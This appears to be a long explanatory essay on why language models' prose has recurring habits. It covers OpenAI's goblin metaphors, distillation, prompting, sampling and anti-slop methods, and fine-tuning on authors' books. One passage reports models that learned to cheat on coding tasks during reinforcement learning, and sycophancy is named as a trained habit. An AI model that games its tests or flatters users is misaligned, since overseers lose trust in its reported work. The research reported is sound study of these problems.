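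The overall frequency may also be the wrong comparison. Much of the post-training fiction consists of fan fiction and other stories about particular characters, whereas the test asked for any story. If only a few hundred training examples answered such an open request, and many of those included a lighthouse, the model could have learned the habit by ordinary imitation. Hamilton and Mimno did find the lighthouse stories concentrated among generic fiction. They suggest, but leave untested, that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and sexual content, leaving the lighthouse keeper as one of the safe options.

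### How ChatGPT came to talk about goblins

OpenAI, which could inspect its own rewards, has published the best-documented account of how a single habit began. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models started to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and the company looked into the model's verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few mentions of goblins and asked colleagues to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

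The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. This personality, "Nerdy", had instructions that called for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response used the word nearly 80 times as often as the average response elsewhere.

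The instructions accounted for some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training had amplified it. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, it tended to give higher scores to the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin". If these words had not affected the reward, the figure should have been around half.

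This reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet a third of the goblins were in other responses. OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, so the habit was spreading to conversations in which nothing rewarded it. OpenAI describes a loop:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
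2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive expression, such as a goblin metaphor.
3. The model uses the expression more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of these answers as examples for SFT.
5. SFT on those examples makes the model still more likely to use the expression.

The evidence for the first three steps is good, although OpenAI has published only summary figures. For the fourth, OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The fifth step is the least certain, because OpenAI doesn't report training the same model without these examples. GPT-5.5 did mention goblins more often than GPT-5.4, as the loop would produce, even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

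OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause, so it added an instruction to Codex's prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Graphite's study of tells dates the overuse of "goblins" to the models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, which suggests the changes to training worked.

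In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the spread under controlled conditions by fine-tuning small Llama and Qwen models on answers that always contained the word "goblin". They trained each model under a different system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, then tested it under others. Models trained under "You are a helpful assistant" used the word under almost every prompt, while those trained under some more unusual prompts mostly used it only under their training prompt.

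The team repeated this with three other habits, including sycophancy, for a total of 120 fine-tuned models. Before training, they measured how much each prompt changed the model's activations compared with no special instruction. The smaller the change, the more widely the habit spread. The size of the change correlated with how narrowly the habit stayed with its prompt, at an average of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. To explain this, Zhao and colleagues suppose that a model's other personas draw on a default persona, so training that alters the default alters them all.

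A habit learned under a special prompt also spread further when the team had first taught the model a different habit without any special prompt. Commercial models go through many rounds of training, which may help explain why a reward for one personality affected all of ChatGPT. However, the goblin runs used SFT on small models, whereas OpenAI's habit began in reinforcement learning.

The same team also tested a way to confine a habit. While the model trains under one prompt, a penalty discourages it from drifting from a chosen reference persona. With SFT, habits that would otherwise have spread stayed largely within their training prompt. In a reinforcement learning test, where models had learned to cheat on 42% to 55% of coding tasks, the penalty reduced cheating to at most 0.2% under every prompt and kept the gains in accuracy.

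### Habits that pass from one model to another

A company that reuses its own model's answers in SFT preserves that model's habits, while training on a competitor's answers can introduce new ones. Training a student model on a teacher model's outputs is called distillation. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) notes that developers already train on the outputs of strong competing models, and warns that a student may indirectly absorb some of its teacher's training data.

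There is strong evidence that grammatical habits pass down in this way. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a student model's teacher from the student's outputs. Shared phrases did not reliably identify the teacher, but students copied their teachers' part-of-speech patterns, such as frequent use of an article followed by an adjective and a noun.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, asked whether the patterns last through further training. They counted sequences of three to five parts of speech in each model's answers, then checked which possible teacher the student resembled more than expected from the general similarity among models. They tested twelve public models that other developers had made by further training two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1's answers. Ten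 of the twelve had received no more of R1's answers. The researchers identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve, whether they used mathematics problems or ordinary conversation. They did not identify it as the teacher of the two base models from before the distillation. In tests on intermediate checkpoints, the patterns emerged during supervised fine-tuning and survived later preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

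All twelve students descend from Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion weights, and larger students might lose their teachers' patterns more easily. The method detects sentence patterns, which readers may not notice, so it doesn't show that the word "delve" or the name Elias spreads in the same way. Still, the result makes distillation a plausible reason why models from unrelated companies write so similarly.

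### Habits that return through the web

Models could also learn from one another without anyone intending it, if people publish model-written text and developers collect it for pretraining. The first of these steps is well supported. In the news collection that Ugwuanyi searched, "delve into" appeared between 1.47 and 1.69 times per million words from 2018 to 2022, then 4.68 times in 2023 and 4.38 times in 2024. The increase coincides with the spread of ChatGPT, though some of it may come from people who picked up the phrase by reading. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that models partly share a vocabulary of overused words across languages. The use of these words had grown less in news writing than in scientific English, and in six languages they had become rarer in the news.

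Evidence for the second half of the loop, in which this text gives later models the same habits, is much weaker. Hamilton and Mimno found "Elara" less than once per million words in the documents used to pretrain Olmo 3, so the model is very unlikely to have learned from the web to use the name so often. "Delve" is an even clearer counterexample. It was still common in web news in 2024, when developers would have been gathering data for many of today's models, yet GPT-6 Astra uses known tells like it less often than people do. Post-training can evidently outweigh what a model learns from the web. The loop could still strengthen habits that nobody has noticed, especially if developers select web pages with a classifier trained on chatbot conversations as examples of good text, as the Olmo 3 team did.

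### Why training rarely rewards a distinctive voice

Nathan Lambert's Interconnects essay is about the absence of a personal voice, which these studies don't measure. It is informed opinion, not backed by experiments.

Lambert first argues that developers average the preferences of many users who disagree about good writing. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the raters like irony and the other half like lyricism, and they score each of three answers out of ten.

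| Answer | Raters who like irony | Raters who like lyricism | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironic | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Lyrical | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Neutral | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The neutral answer has the highest average rating, although it is no rater's favourite. A reward model that learns the average rating will steer the chatbot towards the neutral answer, even if the raters are careful and honest.

Developers also train models to stay neutral on sensitive subjects and to avoid strong opinions, while Lambert thinks the best writing openly takes a position. Preference training has to balance style against helpfulness, clarity and honesty, which are all easier to measure. Good prose can also take longer to read. Most users want information quickly, and raters paid by the item have a reason to prefer an answer they can judge at a glance.

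Finally, Lambert argues that there is little money in better prose and that no company would give up performance in mathematics or coding to get it. The essay's example is GPT-4.5, which wrote slightly better than other models, but OpenAI soon withdrew it because it was slow and expensive. Software agents also produce more and more text that no person will read, which further weakens the incentive.

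These arguments explain blandness better than they explain tics. A goblin metaphor is not neutral, and averaging many tastes should have removed it. Developers have also shown some interest in style, since Anthropic nearly eliminated the em dash from Claude Opus 5.5. But removing a habit that users complain about is much easier than giving a model a voice, which Lambert expects to require a new post-training process from start to finish. He calls such a project affordable but doubts that the resulting model would match the best human writers within a few years.

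## What prompting and sampling can change

Most people who dislike a chatbot's prose can't retrain the model, but they can reword their requests. People who run an open model can also change how it picks words. Both approaches leave the model's weights unchanged, so they can make its habits rarer in the text but can't remove them from the model.

### Raising the temperature

A higher temperature makes a model's less favoured words more frequent, but it also makes nonsensical tokens more frequent. Suppose one sensible word has 99.9% of the probability and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.1% equally. At a temperature of 1, the decoder picks nonsense once in a thousand tokens. At 1.2 it does so about once in fifty, at 1.5 more than once in four, and at 2 about seven times in eight. Real models spread the remainder less evenly, but the same effect ruins long texts at high temperatures.

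Decoders therefore often combine temperature with a filter. One filter, min-p, discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's, such as a tenth. This removes nonsense, but it can also remove the alternatives when a model has collapsed onto one choice. If one name has 95% of the probability, the others share 5%, so none can reach the 9.5% cutoff. A decoder that filters before it applies temperature will then always write that name.

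*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) describes two other sampling methods that target repetition more directly. XTC removes the most probable tokens when they exceed a threshold, but a probable token isn't necessarily overused. DRY blocks sequences that have already occurred several times in the same text, so it can't block a phrase that appears once in each of a thousand stories.

*PRISM* (2026) attributes the loss of variety partly to the learned weights, not just to decoding. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that most pairs of answers stayed very similar even under a sampling method meant to increase variety.

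### Telling the model what to avoid

Adding an instruction takes almost no effort, and there are measurements of how well it works against the "not X but Y" pattern. In *Artificial Epanorthosis* (epanorthosis is the classical name for a speaker's self-correction), Federico Boggia counted the pattern in texts by three sizes of Claude and in human texts of the same genres. The prompts didn't mention the pattern. The table shows how often it occurred per 10,000 words.

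| Genre | People | Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Promotional texts | – | 26.4 |

In speeches, the models used the pattern more than twice as often as people did, but in informal answers they used it only about a sixth as often. Only these two differences were statistically significant, and Boggia notes that neither would remain significant after a strict correction for testing seven genres. The human speakers include Lincoln and Jefferson, so some of the gap in speeches may reflect changes in oratory since their time.

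The counting program also makes many mistakes on human prose. When Boggia checked an Italian version against human annotations, 82% of its hits in model-written text were correct, compared with 17% in human text, where most hits were ordinary contrasts. If the English version makes similar mistakes, people use the pattern much less than the table shows, and the models' excess is larger.

In a test on Italian texts, Boggia added one line to the prompt asking the models to write affirmatively and avoid such phrasing. The rate fell from 39.6 to 10.9 in speeches and from 56.9 to 17.2 in argumentative essays. It also fell from 32.3 to 16.8 in promotional texts, but that drop could be due to chance.

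The new averages are close to the human rates in Italian, about 14 for speeches and 12 for essays, but the instruction didn't bring any single model close to those rates. Sonnet and Opus, the larger models, stopped using the pattern altogether, while Haiku, the smallest, only halved its use and must have stayed well above the human rate.

Two other remedies need more computation but no training. When the model wrote six versions and a program kept the one with the fewest instances of the pattern, the overall rate fell from 59.9 to 20.9. When the model rewrote its draft affirmatively, the pattern disappeared. These results come from only two prompts per genre.

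Boggia also tested a remedy that changes the weights, using an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model or remove. An adapter trained with SFT on 797 plainly worded answers cut Qwen2.5 7B's rate from 75.4 to 1.7. An earlier attempt with DPO on 570 pairs of answers had raised the rate from 60.3 to 68.9.

Developers can also scale an adapter's effect. In another test, running the adapter at three-quarters strength brought the pattern's rate in argumentative essays to 12.3, almost exactly the human rate. But at a quarter strength, promotional texts contained more of the pattern than they did without the adapter.

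Boggia only proposes the remaining remedies, which are removing promotional examples from the training data, changing the preferences used in training, steering token choice with a classifier, and subtracting a direction from the activations. The tests counted only the pattern, so they don't show whether the texts kept their meaning or what replaced the pattern.

Replacement is a particular problem with lists of forbidden words. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages and compared ways to make names repeat less often. They measured the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories have the same name, which averaged 7.3% across the models.

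A general instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't help. The chance of a shared name rose by about one percentage point, which could be accidental. Giving the model a list of its own 20 most common names to avoid lowered the chance to about 1.6%, but most of the remaining repetition came from names that had previously been rare. Gemma 3 27B often used "Hemlock", and Llama 3.3 70B, which had seldom named its characters before, called 78 of them "Zorvath".

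In tests by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, such lists removed more than three quarters of the repetition and displaced some of it, although the researchers conclude that the lists displace repetition without removing it. The clearer drawback is that the names became stranger. The share that appear in official registers fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German.

### Asking for several answers at once

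Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the user asks the model for several responses and their probabilities, without forbidding anything. In their example, the prompt "Tell me a joke about coffee" produced the same joke five times, about a coffee that got mugged. Adding "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities" produced five different jokes, to which the model assigned probabilities from 0.07 to 0.18.

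The idea is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request, which is one particular joke when someone asks for a joke but a list of different jokes when someone asks for five. Ideally, the probabilities the model states also approximate how often the base model would tell each joke, so a user can use them as weights to pick one at random. The user can also ask only for answers below a certain probability, and lowering that threshold made Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers more varied.

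Zhang and colleagues tested this on poems, stories and jokes, using models from 2024 and 2025. They collected 30 answers to each prompt and measured diversity as 100% minus the average cosine similarity between answers. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge quality.

| | One answer per request | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity of poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
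| Diversity of stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Diversity of jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Quality of poems | 61.9 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| Quality of stories | 59.3 | 56.9 | 56.5 |

Diversity rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, while quality fell slightly on average. The drop in quality was larger for small models, with GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash losing an average of 4.3 points on poems. Asking the model to reason before listing its answers raised diversity further but lowered the quality of GPT-4.1's poems from 68.6 to 60.5.

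By these scores, a plain list provides 59% to 89% of the gain in diversity, so the probabilities add relatively little. Human raters agreed for jokes but not for stories. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they rated pairs of stories 2.74 on average for single requests, 2.76 for plain lists and 3.06 for lists with probabilities.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling, which asks for probabilities along with the answers, did no better than a plain request for all the answers at once. On simple questions with up to 100 answers each, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% with verbalized sampling. Asking for probabilities slightly helped an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It may be worth doing for fiction, but there is little reason to do it for simple questions.

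Zhang and colleagues also varied the temperature and the filters. Verbalized sampling gave better results than the ordinary request at the same settings, and combining it with those settings further improved the balance of diversity and quality. Rewording a request can evidently bring out variety in the weights that an ordinary request rarely elicits.

More variety doesn't necessarily make the prose more like human writing. In simulated conversations about giving to charity, verbalized sampling made the model's replies almost as varied as those of real participants, but the model's were still more complex.

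Mozo Quesada and colleagues built verbalized sampling into a method for naming characters:

1. The model writes a story with placeholders for the names.
2. It then proposes five sets of names, each with a probability.
3. A program looks up how common each name is in the model's earlier stories and in the current batch.
4. The program chooses the most probable set in which every name has a share below 2%, or the least used set if there is none. It fills in the names and updates its counts.

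When the models used only placeholders and filled in the names afterwards, Elara was still the most common name for 8 of 19 models. Choosing among the five sets by their stated probabilities, without any counts, reduced the chance of a shared name by 89% on average. The full method reduced it by 95%, to 0.4%, and used 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary generation. In English, 44% of the names were in the official register, much closer to the original 52% than the share with the list of forbidden names.

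Three readers, including one of the authors, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced them. Leaving out ties, they found the new names more natural in 6 of 8 pairs but the original stories more creative in 7 of 10. Neither result is statistically significant.

A slightly milder version of the method barely changed how similar the stories were in content, so it could still produce forty stories about lighthouse keepers with different names.

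### Blocking phrases during generation

Banning a word in the prompt works only if the model follows the instruction. A decoder can enforce the ban, but the usual method blocks single tokens, which can block other words too. If "catatonic" consists of the tokens "cat" and "atonic", blocking "cat" also blocks every other word that begins with that token.

Paech and colleagues' sampler acts only after a whole forbidden phrase has appeared. It returns to the first token of the phrase, multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s) and draws again with a min-p filter. The strength of the ban, s, ranges from 0 (no ban) to 1 (a complete ban). At lower strengths, the phrase stays if the same token is drawn again.

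This allows a word when there is no good alternative. Suppose s is 0.2, so the multiplier is 0.01, and the filter discards tokens less than a tenth as likely as the top one. In an essay about weaving, "tapestry" might have a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "mural", 0.0005. The penalty lowers "tapestry" to 0.0099, still about 20 times the probability of "mural", so the essay keeps the word. In a story where "tapestry" has a probability of 0.3 and "web" 0.1, the penalty lowers "tapestry" to 0.003 and the filter discards it.

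The team compiled the forbidden phrases by comparing 2,000 pieces of creative writing by each model with human texts. Gemma 3 12B used "Elara" about 85,500 times as often as people did. At full strength, the sampler suppressed every pattern on lists of up to 8,000. It also removed every "not X but Y" from the output of a small Qwen model. GPT-5 rated the quality of Gemma's writing slightly higher with the sampler than without it. With the longest list, blocking single tokens instead lowered the rating from 68 to 28.

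The sampler is slow because it discards text and starts again, possibly hundreds of times per answer. With 1,000 forbidden patterns, the same hardware produced about a third as much text as usual, and with 8,000 it produced a twenty-fifth.

Paech and colleagues therefore also developed final token preference optimization (FTPO), which trains the ban into the model's weights. Each time the sampler goes back, it creates a training example from the text so far, the token that began the forbidden phrase and several acceptable alternatives. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, the rejected token is "Elara" and the alternatives include "Nadia" and "Freya".

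Training raises the scores of the alternatives relative to the rejected token. Once an alternative leads by a set margin, training stops pushing it further. A penalty also keeps the scores of all other tokens close to their original values. DPO lacks these safeguards, and training Gemma with it on the same kind of examples damaged the model's writing.

| Gemma 3 12B | Forbidden patterns removed | Writing quality | Variety of vocabulary |
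|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

Llama 3.3 70B was more easily damaged, so the team trained only its output layer, which removed 66% of the forbidden patterns.

GPT-5's quality scores focus on coherence, repetition and formatting, so they don't show whether a reader would think a person wrote the text. Paech and colleagues leave human ratings and tests with detectors to future work. Their suppression figures count only the listed patterns. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested a Gemma model trained with FTPO and found that the banned names had become rarer but new ones had become common.

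### Imitating a person from samples

The methods so far work best when someone can say exactly what is wrong with the text. Samples of a person's writing could convey a whole style without anyone describing it. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested this with 400 ordinary authors of news articles, emails, Reddit posts and blogs. They gave six models a summary of one of an author's texts and five samples of that author's writing, and asked for a new text in the same style. Separate software, trained on human texts, then judged whether the new text and the original had the same author.

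| Texts by GPT-4o that passed as the author's | Without samples | With five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93% | 95% |
| Emails | 85% | 96% |
| Reddit posts | 57% | 64% |
| Blog posts | 8% | 19% |

The scores for news were nearly as high when the model had no samples, so they are not evidence of imitation. The software was probably responding to the subject and format, which the summary had largely fixed. Blogs are a harder test, and between 17% and 21% of the imitations passed for all six models. Increasing the samples from two to ten made little difference. Choosing samples on the same topic made the blog imitations worse.

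*PERSONALBENCH* (Sawant, 2026) measures imitation with LUAR, an embedding model trained on millions of Reddit posts to give similar embeddings to texts by the same author. A higher cosine similarity between two texts' embeddings means the texts are more likely to share an author.

As a baseline, Sawant compared posts that 50 bloggers wrote between 1999 and 2004. Sets of posts by the same blogger had an average similarity of 0.756, compared with 0.626 for sets by different bloggers. Sawant then had Qwen 3 32B write posts on topics from each blog, using four prompts.

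| Information about the author in the prompt | Similarity to the author |
|---|---|
| None | 0.484 |
| Five of the author's posts | 0.508 |
| A description of the author's style, which the model wrote after reading up to ten posts | 0.502 |
| The author's posts, posts by others as examples to avoid, and figures such as average sentence length | 0.494 |

None of these methods changes the model's weights, so the results don't show what fine-tuning could do. The best prompt raised similarity to the author by only 0.024 compared with giving no information, about a sixth of the gain the model would need to be as close to the author as an unrelated blogger is. Qwen's posts for different authors had an average similarity of 0.858 to one another.

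The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the model. The bloggers chose what to write about and how to present it, while the model had to turn a neutral summary into two or three paragraphs, so some of the gap may come from format. LUAR's training also included no model-written text. Sawant found a similar gap with a second model, GLM-4 32B, but no human readers checked the results.

Anand and colleagues removed much of what one detector recognises in several models by changing the models' activations, without changing their architecture or weights. Sawant's conclusion that a model's style is "architecturally embedded" therefore goes too far.

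Sawant also had GLM-4 list five distinctive traits for each author and check the new posts for them. Posts based on a style description had 54% of the traits, compared with 43% for the authors' own posts and 38% for posts written without any information about the author. Yet the description hardly affected the LUAR score.

Newer and larger models did little better in Gupta and Ishihara (2026), *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* The researchers chose 100 Amazon reviewers with very consistent styles. They gave each of six models three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and asked for a review of a different kind of product. They also used LUAR, but measured distance, which is 1 minus the similarity. The average distance was 0.197 between reviews by the same person and 0.371 between reviews by different people. They counted an imitation as successful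 if its distance from the samples was below 0.265.

Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, with an average distance of 0.300 from the target author. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.5% of the time, with an average distance of 0.377. The four models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI almost never succeeded, and they were further from the target author than a different human reviewer typically is.

Much of Gemini's success came from copying. With each of two prompts, its reviews contained roughly 700 exact sentence matches with the samples, although one prompt forbade copying. Two sets of genuine reviews by the same people had only 58 such matches. Claude had at most 17, so its few successes are more likely to be real imitation. Detailed style advice made little difference to most of the models and made Grok 4.1 Fast noticeably worse.

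Typography may account for some of the distance between models and people. Gupta and Ishihara also trained classifiers to tell the six models and the human reviewers apart. Their list of the words most useful to the classifiers includes "I've", "don't" and "you're" twice each, probably because some texts have straight apostrophes and others curly ones. LUAR might respond to such differences too.

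Prompting and sampling can reliably reduce a habit that someone has identified, such as a construction or a favourite name, and can make a set of answers more varied. They mostly leave in place the combination of many small preferences that nobody lists in a prompt, such as the preference for participial clauses, which Reinhart and colleagues found even when models had a sample to match. The evidence on imitation is limited, mainly because none of the three studies tested a model newer than January 2026 or used more than ten samples per author, which is far less text than current models can read at once.

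## Fine-tuning on one author's books

Fine-tuning can train a model on everything an author has published, rather than showing it a few samples in a prompt. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the output of both methods with the work of trained human writers. The researchers had lawsuits over training data in mind, but their experiment also directly tests whether further training can remove the default style.

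### Fifty authors and their imitators

Five doctoral students of English literature helped choose 50 authors, including Ernest Hemingway, Virginia Woolf, Han Kang and Tony Tulathimutte. Eight of the 50 have won the Nobel Prize.

The task was to write an excerpt of up to 450 words in the style of one of these authors, covering the same events as a real passage by that author. The prompt contained 20 samples of the author's work, the students' description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of what the excerpt should contain. In the summary for Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie, for example, a character called Ifemelu talks frankly at a dinner party about dating a white man.

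The human writers were 28 people from leading American writing programmes, nearly all of whom had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing. They earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit. Three of them imitated each author, producing 150 excerpts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote 50 excerpts from the same prompts.

For author fine-tuning, the team chose 30 living authors and used only GPT-4o, because customers could not fine-tune the other two models in the same way at the time. They made a separate model for each author:

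1. They bought the author's books as e-books and cut the text into passages of 250 to 650 words that made sense on their own.
2. GPT-4o described what happens in each passage, including the characters and whether the narration is in the first or third person.
3. Each training example paired a request with the author's real passage. The request gave the description and the number of words, and asked for the author's style and voice.
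4. Supervised fine-tuning went through the examples three times for most authors, but only once for Margaret Atwood, Kazuo Ishiguro, Salman Rushdie and Haruki Murakami, who had written more.

This method is called instruction back-translation because it starts from a good answer and works back to a request that fits it. Model-written text appears only in the requests. The model learns to produce the answers, all of which a human author wrote.

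The team excluded from the training data the passage that the human writers had imitated, but kept the rest of that book. Each of the 30 models then produced one excerpt, which was compared with all three human excerpts for that author. The team generated a new excerpt if the first one omitted required content or repeated the original word for word. Finally, they used the ordinary GPT-4o to correct grammar, spelling and any awkward or inconsistent passages.

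That last step may have given the models a small advantage, because the human excerpts do not seem to have had the same correction. One that readers saw contains the misspelling "fanatasizing". The results therefore apply to edited output from a fine-tuned model.

The 28 writers also served as judges, though never of their own work, alongside 516 college-educated general readers from Britain and the United States. The judges saw a human excerpt and a model's excerpt in random order, without knowing who had written either. To judge quality, they chose the better-written excerpt. To judge fidelity, they also saw the author's real passage and chose the excerpt that better captured its style and voice. They had to explain every choice in two or three sentences. Three writers and about 20 general readers judged each pair on each question, for a total of 10,920 judgements.

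### What the odds ratios mean

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. The odds ratio here is the odds that readers choose a model's excerpt divided by the odds that they choose a human one. It is 1 if readers have no preference, higher if they prefer the model's excerpts and lower if they prefer the human ones.

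These ratios look more dramatic than the preferences behind them. Suppose a model's excerpt wins 75% of the time. Its odds are 3 to 1 and the human excerpt's are 1 to 3, so the odds ratio is 3 ÷ ⅓ = 9, although the model won only three times as often. In general, if the model wins with probability p,

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

The table uses this formula to convert the ratios into the share of comparisons that the models won. The results match the paper's probabilities for the fine-tuned models but are approximate for the prompted models, because those ratios are averages over three models.

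| | Prompted models: odds ratio | Prompted models: share won | Fine-tuned models: odds ratio | Fine-tuned models: share won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, fidelity | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Trained readers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, fidelity | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the trained readers' initial preference for human writing as six- to eight-fold. But by the formula, these readers chose the human excerpt about two and a half times as often as the model's.

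Trained readers preferred the human excerpts on both questions when the models were only prompted, and the models' excerpts on both after fine-tuning. This reversal is still large, but it is much clearer for fidelity than for quality. The 95% confidence interval for the trained readers' odds ratio on quality is 1.16 to 3.02, which corresponds to the fine-tuned excerpts winning 52% to 63% of comparisons. A cautious summary is that trained readers found the fine-tuned excerpts at least as well written as those by MFA writers and considerably closer to the author's style.

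General readers never preferred the human excerpts on average. Agreement among them was very low, with a kappa of at most 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The trained readers' kappa was between 0.41 and 0.67. One general reader's choice therefore reveals little about an excerpt, but the average over thousands of choices clearly favours the models.

The confidence intervals account for each reader judging several pairs, but they don't fully account for how few texts the fine-tuned models wrote. Readers judged 30 model excerpts in this condition, and another excerpt from the same model might have done better or worse.

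### Thirty authors, two books or twenty-two

The fine-tuned excerpt won more than half of its comparisons on fidelity for 29 of the 30 authors, and on quality for 28. The median win rate was 83% for fidelity and 67% for quality. Compared with the prompted models' results for the same author, fine-tuning raised the win rate by a median of 34.2 percentage points for fidelity and 13.4 for quality. For six authors, it lowered the quality win rate or left it unchanged.

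These results pool both groups of readers, but general readers made 63 of the 72 judgements per author on each question, so they mostly measure general readers' taste. With only one excerpt per model, the results also can't show whether a model usually writes well or happened to produce a good page.

The share of comparisons a model won had no clear relation to how much its author had published. Tulathimutte had published two books, while Murakami's model was trained on 22. The comparisons could have missed a real relation, because results based on one excerpt are noisy and the four authors whose models were trained for only one pass through the examples were among the most prolific. But two books can evidently be enough to change a model's prose considerably.

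Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. The MFA writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. This comparison overstates the savings, because 100,000 words of separate excerpts are not a novel and, as Chakrabarty and colleagues point out, the model's cost excludes the human work of steering and editing. The price is still low for someone who only wants different prose from a chatbot.

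### What readers disliked about the prompted excerpts

The trained readers' explanations suggest what fine-tuning changed. In one comparison, a character of Tulathimutte's comes out as gay by email. The prompted GPT-4o wrote that he toggled between subject lines as if they were tarot cards, and that the following weeks stretched out like an overcooked spaghetti noodle. All three readers preferred the human version. They objected to GPT-4o's clichés and overwrought metaphors, and to its ending, which explained what the paragraph had already made clear.

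The fine-tuned model's version of the same scene was crude, funny and full of internet slang, like Tulathimutte's own prose. All three readers preferred it to the same human excerpt, which seemed distant or plain by comparison. One praised the model's "idiosyncratic narrative voice".

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed such explanations more closely. General readers mostly wrote about flow, organisation and clarity, and often said that one excerpt was "easier to follow". Trained readers discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. This helps to explain why the two groups disagreed about the prompted models, since their prose is usually smooth and orderly and readers who value clarity have little reason to mark it down.

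This paper is a second report on the same experiment rather than an independent replication. The design and the number of trained judges, drawn from the writers themselves, are the same, but there are only 131 general readers. The trained judges preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the models were prompted, and the models' writing in 62% after fine-tuning. Both preferences are stronger than those for quality in the table. The percentages may count each pair by the majority vote of its three trained judges, since 124 of 150 pairs is 82.7%.

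Chakrabarty and Dhillon also interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them they had sometimes preferred a model's work. Many said they could no longer confidently tell high-quality AI writing from human writing. Some began to value writing more for the process and intention behind it, and less for the quality of the result.

### How much clichés account for

The detector results changed even more than the readers' preferences. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted models' excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned models' excerpts, or one text in 30. GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted models' excerpts and none of the fine-tuned models'. Neither detector flagged any of the human excerpts.

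Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that the readers' preferences reversed because fine-tuning removes the quirks of AI prose, such as clichés. To test this, they first compared Pangram's scores with the trained readers' choices. With the prompted models, a score of 1 (AI) rather than 0 (human) divided an excerpt's odds of being chosen by 6.3 for fidelity and by about 7.5 for quality. After fine-tuning, this penalty largely disappeared.

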